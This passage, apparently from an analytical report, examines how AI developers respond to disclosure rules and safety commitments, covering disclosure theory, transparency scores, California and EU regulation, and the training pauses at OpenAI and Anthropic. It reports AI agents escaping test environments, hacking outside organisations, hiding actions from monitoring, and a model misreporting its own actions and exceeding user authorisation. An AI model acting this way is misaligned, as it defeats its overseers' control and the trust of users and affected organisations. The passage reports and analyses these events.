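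Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is that his models are for contests in which actors can coerce each other, whereas EU governments meet repeatedly and trade votes across issues. This is plausible, and his new model beats the weighted mean on the 37 issues where he expected more conflict. But to use this distinction, a forecaster would have to know in advance whether a dispute will be coercive. The European Commission and the large developers deal with each other repeatedly over many issues, which suggests using the weighted mean. A dispute between the United States and China over chips looks more coercive.

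The new model's best result depends heavily on a single input. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' estimates of resolve on the nine issues with 50 for every actor, the model's average error rose from 8.9 to 22.2 points, nearly twice that of the weighted mean. Either resolve is very important or nine issues are too few to tell. He had also designed the model and tested it on decisions that the EU had already made. Even with these advantages, its average error on the full set was higher than the 19.5 points that Gerald Schneider and colleagues reported for a rival model in 2010.

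That rival was a version of the Nash bargaining solution, John Nash's answer to the question of which deal rational bargainers would strike. The weighted mean is closely related to it. Suppose an agreement at *x* is worth *K* − *sᵢ*(*x* − *xᵢ*)² to actor *i*, where *xᵢ* is its position and *sᵢ* its salience, and that failing to agree is worth 0. If *cᵢ* is the actor's influence, the solution is the *x* that maximises the product of

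(*K* − *sᵢ*(*x* − *xᵢ*)²)^*cᵢ*

over all the actors. When *K* is large, so that everyone badly wants a deal, this is almost the same as minimising the sum of *cᵢsᵢ*(*x* − *xᵢ*)², and the *x* that does so is exactly the weighted mean.

Simple averaging would give the same forecast whether European governments were rational actors who dreaded failure or officials who split the difference out of habit, so its success doesn't show that they were irrational. Forecasters need a good measure of what each actor wants and how much it cares, which mattered more in these tests than working out who would threaten whom.

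### Experts, tournaments and questions about AI

Most forecasts of how governments or companies will react come from people who use no formal model. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock tested 284 such people, all professional commentators or advisers, by collecting tens of thousands of their forecasts over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that explain every developer's behaviour by profit or every state's by the pursuit of power.

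Bueno de Mesquita agrees with Tetlock about the experts. He argues that their training gives them facts but no reliable way to turn them into predictions, so he asks them only for inputs. In *Limits of Prediction* (2019), published in the CIA's journal, an intelligence analyst concedes that even the most seasoned colleagues are reduced to "throwing darts" when they forecast a wholly new development. This is an untested opinion, but a first licensing rule for AI models would be such a development.

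Later work was more encouraging. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning team, found that the top 2 percent of their forecasters in one year usually did well again the next, so their success wasn't just luck. These "superforecasters" mostly relied on base rates and frequent small updates. But the questions typically resolved within about a year and often concerned familiar kinds of events, such as elections and ceasefires.

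Several organisations now put similar questions about AI to forecasters. Metaculus lets anyone enter a probability on its public website, the RAND Forecasting Initiative runs a platform aimed at policymakers, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts. Once a question resolves, anyone can calculate a Brier score for the forecasts. But a platform's overall score is of little help to a regulator, because it mixes questions about rules and company conduct with questions about elections, epidemics and test results. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament, it found that participants had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Someone can misjudge the technology and still be right about how developers will respond to a law, or the reverse.

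Even a score for AI policy questions alone can mislead. AI-related bills in the US Congress almost always fail, so someone who gave each bill counted for GPS-BENCH a 2.5 percent chance of passing, without reading any of them, would have a Brier score of about 0.024, close to the perfect score of 0. Scores are useful when the default guess could well be wrong, as on whether a particular developer will hand over its test results by the deadline.

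Role-play has also been used in AI policy, in an exercise called Intelligence Rising. Participants play the leaders of AI companies and governments over several simulated years, choosing which technologies to develop and whether to cooperate, and facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes patterns that facilitators saw repeatedly across 43 of these games, such as races between companies and the difficulty of getting states to cooperate. These are qualitative observations for exploring possible futures. They don't give probabilities for dated events, so they provide no accuracy rate to compare with the 62 percent in Green's disputes.

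A role-play about AI could produce a forecast that can be checked against the outcome. Before a rule takes effect, organisers could list the possible responses of a named developer, have ten or more groups act out its negotiation with the regulator, and publish how often each response came up. If seven of ten groups ended with partial disclosure, the forecast probability of partial disclosure would be 0.7. The organisers would have to narrow the exercise from the whole future of AI to one decision with a deadline, and repeat it for many rules, because a single correct forecast could easily be luck.

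## How developers have answered demands for disclosure

Economic theory predicts that if firms can prove what they claim and customers read silence as bad news, every firm except the worst will reveal its quality, even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman derived this result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). AI developers have since faced voluntary requests from researchers, a Californian law and formal demands from the EU, so their responses can now be compared with the prediction.

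### How silence unravels

Suppose an outside laboratory has tested four developers' models for safety and scored them 80, 60, 40 and 20. Customers know the four scores but not which developer got which. Each developer can publish the certificate showing its score or stay silent, and customers pay according to the score they expect.

If all four developers stay silent, customers value each at the average score, 50. The developer with 80 therefore gains by publishing. The other three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes. The one with 20 can stay silent, but everyone can now work out its score.

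The same reasoning applies to any number of firms, because the best firm in a silent group is above the group's average unless all the firms are equally good. Vague claims don't help either. If a developer proves only that it scored "at least 40", sceptical customers assume it scored exactly 40.

The result changes if publishing harms the developer, for instance by revealing trade secrets. Suppose the harm to each developer is equivalent to losing 15 points. The developer with 40 would keep only 25 if it published, so it prefers to stay silent and share the average of 30 with the weakest developer. The developer with 60 still publishes, because it keeps 45 and would get only 40 in a silent group of three. Two of the four developers therefore publish.

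A good developer may also stay silent because publishing would hurt it more than its rivals. Suppose the best developer would lose 50 points by publishing, because it has the most valuable secrets, and the others would lose nothing. It stays silent, which raises the average of the silent group. The developer with 40 points can now get about 47 by staying silent too, so only the developer with 60 publishes. A customer who assumed that the silent developers were the worst would misjudge the best one.

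Customers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. If publishing itself loses a developer no points but customers value any silent developer at 50 whatever the others have done, the developers with 80 and 60 publish and the other two don't. The same two publish when customers are sceptical and publishing loses a developer 15 points. A forecaster who sees only who published can't tell whether publishing loses developers points or customers are too trusting.

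### Too little suspicion

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the prediction in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). In each round of their experiment, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or stayed silent. Senders couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high guess. In equilibrium, receivers treat silence as a 1, and senders reveal every higher number.

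In practice, senders showed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. If receivers guess 2.2 on average after silence, for example, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected, and found that senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average and strongly related to their decisions to withhold. The senders behaved much as the theory assumes, and the prediction failed mainly because the receivers weren't sceptical enough. Receivers did better when they got repeated feedback about the true numbers.

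Alan Mathios found a similar pattern in supermarkets in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them, while many fattier ones didn't. When the labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so buyers apparently hadn't assumed that unlabelled dressings were the fattiest.

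AI customers rarely get the feedback that helped the receivers in the laboratory. A company that buys a model from a secretive developer will usually never learn what was in the training data. This suggests that forecasters should expect developers to publish good news, withhold much of the rest, and disclose more to a suspicious regulator than to the public.

### Three years of the Transparency Index

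The longest record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. It gives each developer a point for every one of 100 kinds of information that it discloses, such as the sources of its training data, the computing power it used and how it tests for risks. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report these results:

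| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Main source | Public information | Developers' own reports | Developers' reports or public information |

Neither the rise nor the fall reflects only a change in openness. In 2024 the researchers began asking developers to submit reports, and the developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also assessed four developers for the first time, and all four scored low: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

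Disclosure did decline in some respects. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, revealed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Developers also became less willing to take part in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 74 percent of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30 percent in 2025.

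Under the disclosure theorem, most developers should have scored close to 100. IBM came close with 95, and it disclosed six kinds of information that no other developer did. The theorem implies that this would press the next-best developers to follow. But seven of the 13 developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged only 36.

The Index also offers a rough test of forecasting from past conduct. Six developers appear in all three editions. Among them, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs and Anthropic moved from the lower half to the top two places. A forecaster who expected the 2023 order to persist would have ranked only three of the 15 pairs correctly, while random guessing would get seven or eight right on average. The new indicators may explain some of this, but a developer's openness in 2023 was a poor guide to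 its openness in 2025.

### Priorities or costs

The 2025 scores ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that disclosure mostly reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. If they are right, a forecaster needs to know each company's leadership and habits. But differing costs could produce the same spread, as they did among the four imaginary developers, even if every company cared equally about transparency.

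Some of the evidence fits well with the explanation that developers withhold information when disclosing it has serious drawbacks for them. Developers were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models, and more forthcoming about their tests of capabilities and risks. Disclosing training data may reveal valuable secrets and invite copyright claims. If low scores came only from a lack of interest, developers would neglect disclosures with few drawbacks as much as those with many.

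The difference in disclosure between business models also fits the rational-actor model. Four of the 13 developers (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM found that these four scored, on average, about five times as many points as the others on data, labour and computing power. Business customers may insist on knowing what went into a model, in which case a developer that didn't tell them would risk losing sales. Amazon is an exception, because its overall score was in the middle of the 13.

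Other comparisons are harder to explain by what developers stand to lose. A developer that lets anyone download its model has already given away some of its secrets, so it should have less to lose from further disclosure. Yet among developers that do this, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. In one year, Meta's score halved and Mistral's fell by more than two thirds. Disclosure may have become riskier for them, for instance because of copyright lawsuits, but such large, sudden drops look more like a change of policy. Effort also matters, since the companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

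The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies share an incentive to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. This explanation assumes that companies weigh gains against losses, which fits poorly with their broader conclusion.

The spread alone therefore can't settle the question. A better test would be an event that changed one developer's costs but not its leadership or the public's interest in AI. In 2025, for example, Anthropic settled a copyright case for 1.5 billion dollars, which may have reduced what it could lose by describing its old training data. Researchers could check whether a developer discloses more after such a settlement than similar developers without one. The answer would help lawmakers, because protecting developers from lawsuits over what they disclose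 would help a lot if costs explain their silence, but very little if they aren't interested in disclosing.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how four developers responded. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted summaries, while xAI sued to block the law, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that the law took its property and violated its freedom of speech.

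OpenAI's summary listed broad categories, such as public data and data from partners. Google posted a similarly short statement covering products from its search engine to YouTube, but admitted that its data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Even so, Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the summaries is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

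They also argue that a developer might rationally refuse to comply, because admitting what it trained on could expose it to much larger claims under copyright or privacy law. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, but California's attorney general can probably do so under the state's general unfair competition law, which carries a penalty of up to 2,500 dollars per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and even then they can't collect that penalty.

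Like the choice between a fine and the cost of compliance, this is easy to write down. If silence leads to a penalty *s*, and disclosure raises the probability of losing a lawsuit worth *L* by *d*, staying silent is cheaper when

*s* < *dL*.

If a developer faces a single penalty of 2,500 dollars for not disclosing, and losing a lawsuit would cost as much as Anthropic's settlement, silence is cheaper when disclosure raises the probability of losing by more than about two in a million. But this depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californian users, the penalty could reach 2.5 billion dollars, and disclosure would be cheaper however much it raised the probability of losing.

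Three of the four developers didn't stay silent, so the simplest version of this argument failed. The argument does better if developers can also choose how much to reveal. A vague summary avoids openly breaking the law while giving a copyright owner little to use in court. This fits what OpenAI and Google did, but is a weaker match for Anthropic's longer summary. xAI's lawsuit could come from the same calculation or from a general dislike of disclosure, which its score of 14 in the Index would also suggest.

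Developers had a chance to influence the law before they had to decide whether to comply, so a forecast of compliance alone would have missed part of their response. Opponents of the bill complained that it was vague and threatened trade secrets. Lawmakers then changed the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. By the time the law took effect, compliance had become much easier.

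The law also does not meet the theorem's condition that firms can prove their claims. Outsiders can rarely tell from a model's answers what its developer trained it on. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later abandoned random checks. From 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. If AI developers expect similarly weak checks, a published summary is poor evidence of what they did.

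### Silence on Hugging Face

Large developers have lawyers to read new rules, but thousands of smaller ones also publish models. Many use Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets, where each item can have a description called a card. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million cards for references to the EU's AI Act. They collected the data in September 2026, about a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

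Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033 percent, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. In 81 percent of these, the publisher claimed to comply or stated who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two. Some publishers passed the responsibility to whoever used the model. In nine cards, the publisher claimed that the Act didn't apply, and in one of those cards the publisher mistook a threshold in the Commission's non-binding guidance for part of the law.

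This isn't a compliance rate, because many of the items are hobby projects or datasets to which the main duties don't apply, and open-source models have a partial exemption. A publisher can also provide everything the Act requires without mentioning the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be a lack of awareness or templates, or companies handling compliance elsewhere. Their call for "immediate action" is therefore stronger than their evidence. A better measure would check whether the required documents exist for the models the Act covers.

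Earlier research examined what dataset cards contain, but not whether each publisher had a legal duty to provide that information. Of 11,682 popular dataset cards, only 3.47 percent described where the data came from, and 6.81 percent had a section on bias and limitations. Information is therefore often missing, whether or not anyone mentions the law.

Other users on Hugging Face seem to put little pressure on silent publishers. Of more than a million discussions there, 15 alleged a violation of the Act. One person started ten of those, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three of them. The theorem depends on readers noticing silence and penalising it, and there is hardly any sign that Hugging Face users do this.

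The study also reports that the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, wrote that it had retired them partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. A count of disclosures would miss this response. Withdrawing an old model that earns little may be cheaper than writing the documents.

### The EU's questions

The European Commission's AI Office reads developers' disclosures with much more suspicion than the average customer does. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers a document titled "Simple request for information" on 24 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then but now expected developers to be prepared.

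The European Commission asked AI developers about copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August. The requests went to more than 30 companies, including several Chinese ones, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

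If that count is right, nearly every company answered, as each of the main forecasting methods would have predicted. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly, and the maximum fine far exceeds the cost of preparing a reply. Companies also routinely answer letters from regulators. The high response rate therefore doesn't favour one model of their behaviour over another. The replies are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how complete they were.

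The case of OpenAI and Anthropic is more informative. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient before sending its formal requests. Their partial disclosure resembles what the senders did in the laboratory, except that the AI Office could demand the rest.

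The Office then asked both companies for more information about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists that it had sent them specific questions on 6 November, according to ECO, although Bloomberg's unnamed sources date the approach to October. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The French technology site KultureGeek, in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

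Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. This could mean that they withheld some cases or, as she also suggested, that they didn't know about them. A company calculating its own interest would report incidents that a victim is likely to reveal anyway and hide those that nobody outside could discover, while a poorly informed company would miss both kinds. The Commission could test this by comparing the companies' reports with their internal records, but it would have to verify those records itself. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

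In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might be delayed until January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would give the companies a stronger reason to resist, because their answers could become evidence for a fine.

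The companies could also argue that the Act doesn't cover internal testing, because it exempts some research. Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in the press take this view, while Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. A forecaster who relied on the companies' record would expect them to keep answering, while one who weighed the possible fine against the cost of a dispute might expect them to invoke the exemption. Unlike the first round of requests, formal proceedings could therefore show which forecast is better.

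## How developers have acted on safety commitments and rules

Disclosure is a smaller burden on a developer than securing its models, halting training or giving up a release. Since 2023, developers have promised to do all of these in some circumstances, and in 2026 some of the promises became burdensome to keep. In the payoff forecast below, the developer cares about money and its market position, and in the record forecast, it keeps doing what it did before.

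### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody had the job of checking compliance, and breaking a promise carried no penalty.

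Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their promises, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent, or 52 percent in another version of the paper. The average for the security of model weights was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

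A payoff-maximising company that faces no penalty for breaking its promises should keep only those that are easy to keep or attract customers. Some of the scores fit this. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first promises, reports a similar pattern. Companies had promised to reward people who report flaws, but the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards).

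A forecast based on the companies' records would have been much the same. The first seven companies to sign scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Testing one forecast against the other would require scores from before July 2023, to show which companies changed their behaviour after signing.

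The low security score of 17 percent is also ambiguous, because it measures what companies disclosed and their actual security could be better. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to publish how. Some signatories barely develop models. Under the same scoring, 14 companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make any.

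### Who signed the EU's code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every provider whether it signs or not. Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, and according to TechInformed none of them was Chinese.

| Response | Companies | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others | OpenAI: a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe |
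| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | The rest is "overreach" |
| Refused | Meta | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go beyond the Act |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that companies that don't sign will face more inspections. A payoff-maximising company signs if these benefits outweigh the burden of the Code's additions to the AI Act. Google signed even though it disliked the rules and warned about trade secrets and slow approvals, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

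Meta's refusal fits the same calculation if the Code would have cost it more. If signing saves a company 20 million euros, the company signs when the extra measures cost 15 million and refuses when they cost 25 million. An outsider could hardly have estimated Meta's costs that precisely before it announced its decision, so the model can explain the refusal only in hindsight. Meta's record on the White House promises wouldn't have helped predict it either, because Meta and Amazon both scored 67 percent and Amazon signed the Code.

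Meta doesn't seem to refuse voluntary commitments simply out of habit. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta still hadn't joined a voluntary White House programme to which OpenAI, Google and others submitted their models for review. But Meta did join a second voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, a few days after Google, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. It had been working on such labels since February 2024, so joining probably required few changes. Its decision is therefore consistent both with weighing the burden of each code and with only signing up to what it already does.

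xAI was more predictable. In July 2025 it accepted the Code's duties on safety but not those on transparency and copyright, and it later sued to block California's training-data law. A forecaster who had concluded from the Code that xAI resists revealing its data would have been right about California, while one who had concluded that it opposes regulation in general would have missed its signature on the safety chapter. A narrow disposition worked better here, though it is easier to pick the right one afterwards. Fear of copyright claims could also explain both decisions.

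### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this requirement with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams.

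| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor is close and can't make that argument | No commitment to delay |

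The policy doesn't list the third situation, but it follows from the other two. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This resembles the trust dilemma from the race models, in which each player holds back only if the others do. Anthropic's condition is hard to meet because it applies to all competitors. If there were four, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all four would do so would be 41 percent.

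A forecaster who treated Anthropic as a payoff-maximising company would have expected it to drop a pledge that threatened its position, while one who looked only at the pledge's survival since 2023 would have expected the pledge to stay. The first forecast was better, and the pledge's survival was weaker evidence of commitment than it looked. By Anthropic's own account, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others moved ahead, so nobody had seen it keep the pledge when doing so would have done it serious harm.

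Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge also had an escape clause. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. A forecaster who had studied the revisions would therefore have known that Anthropic had already weakened the promise. Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog of a later version, so the policy's wording is a poor guide to what the company will do a year later.

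The change is evidence against the forecast that Anthropic will keep its written promises however burdensome they become. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's goals. A company interested only in profit would drop a burdensome promise, but so would one interested only in reducing total risk, if it believed that pausing alone would increase that risk. The two would act differently if they had a clear lead. The company trying to reduce risk would delay, while the one seeking profit would look for reasons to deny that it was ahead. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, so outsiders would need their own estimate to tell which goal explains its behavior.

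Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first, but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments nobody would follow. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If several companies do, a forecaster would have to work out whether they copied Anthropic or faced the same competition.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

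After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that the extra monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

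The simplest race models predict that no developer will slow down alone, because its rivals gain from any delay. Taken literally, that prediction was wrong, since OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks. But the pause was limited, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and its work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says it restarted the largest run on 28 August, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Models in which developers choose how much care to take, such as Armstrong and colleagues' model, allow for this much caution.

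The simple models also put all the danger at the end of the race, whereas an escaped agent can harm its developer immediately. A payoff-maximising developer should pause if

days paused × cost per day < reduction in the probability of another incident × cost of an incident.

Suppose each day of a pause costs 20 million euros and another incident would cost 2 billion in lost customers, legal claims and repairs. A two-week pause costs 280 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of an incident by more than 14 percentage points. If an incident would cost only 500 million, the pause would have to lower the probability by more than 56 points. The calculation can therefore justify either decision, depending on numbers that outsiders don't know.

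The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools.

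OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It had sent teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments and repaired the flaws they found. OpenAI itself decided to restart, and disclosed this only on 23 October. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

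OpenAI's record did little to help forecast the first pause, because the company had little history of responding to such an incident. By September there was a precedent, and a forecaster who expected another short pause, some repairs and a restart would have been right, even about the approximate length. A forecast based on OpenAI's incentives would have been the same, since those had barely changed. The second pause is therefore evidence that OpenAI behaves consistently, but not that it decides by weighing payoffs.

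Anthropic reacted similarly to its own incidents. In a post at the end of August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did this six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a developer that hasn't promised to pause may still choose to.

### A shelved release

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In tests, the model had misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

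A purely commercial company might have made the same decision as OpenAI, even though it looks like unilateral restraint, because businesses won't pay much for an assistant that misstates what it has done to their files. Jain also said that training had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the improvement rather than all its revenue.

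A forecast based on a developer's record depends on which part of the record the forecaster uses. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A forecaster extrapolating from that would have expected OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra, while one using only the pauses of the previous two months would have been more doubtful. Recent conduct was the better guide, probably because the escapes had changed the possible consequences of a bad release.

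Two weeks later, Meta released Muse Wonder and claimed, without publishing benchmarks, that it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). In race models, the danger of restraint is that a rival will gain ground in this way. But press reports in August had already said that Meta was aiming for an October release, so there is no sign that it was taking advantage of OpenAI's decision.

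### Why a developer might stop

OpenAI said it paused in August because its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks. That may be true, but a company with other motives would say the same. Details that we would expect under one motive but not another are more useful evidence of why it paused.

Security concerns fit the details of OpenAI's pause best. OpenAI stopped the work in which models could run code or reach the internet, moved its safety research to secured systems first, and resumed after repairs. It continued its other training, which a company that mainly wanted to slow AI development would have had little reason to do. At the August briefing, chief scientist Jakob Pachocki instead described an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

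A company concerned about its reputation would publicise a pause more than a restart. OpenAI's disclosures are consistent with this, since it disclosed the September incident after five days and the restart after 22. But OpenAI had an innocent reason to wait, because it had found a flaw in widely used software that attackers could have exploited.

Legal motives are hard to separate from security motives. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations could sue, and regulators may also take an interest. In October a European Commission official said that the AI Act doesn't apply during testing but does if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico. On that reading, better containment keeps a developer's research outside the Act. The official spoke after both pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could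 have anticipated the argument. Security, liability and expected regulation are each a reason for the same pause.

Sincere concern about safety would be easiest to recognise if a developer held back against its own interests and got no public credit, but outsiders rarely learn of such cases. The pauses are compatible with sincere concern. OpenAI had committed in another statement to slow down or stop when it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, and it presented the August pause as fulfilling that commitment. But the pause also protected the company, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if safety and its own interests clearly conflicted.

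Adding more companies strengthens the evidence only if they decide independently. Suppose the payoff forecast gave a 0.7 probability that each of five developers would take some action, the record forecast gave 0.5, and all five took it. If they decided independently, the odds in favour of the payoff forecast rise by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. If four of them copied the first, the factor is 1.4. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other after similar incidents, so counting them as two independent cases would overstate the evidence.

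Stated reasons deserve more weight when they embarrass the company or commit it to something others can check. Jain's admission that a new model was less honest about its work, for example, was embarrassing. Anthropic's conditions for delay can be checked, because researchers can record now what the company should do if a competitor proves its models safe, then see whether the company does it.

### Changing the rule instead

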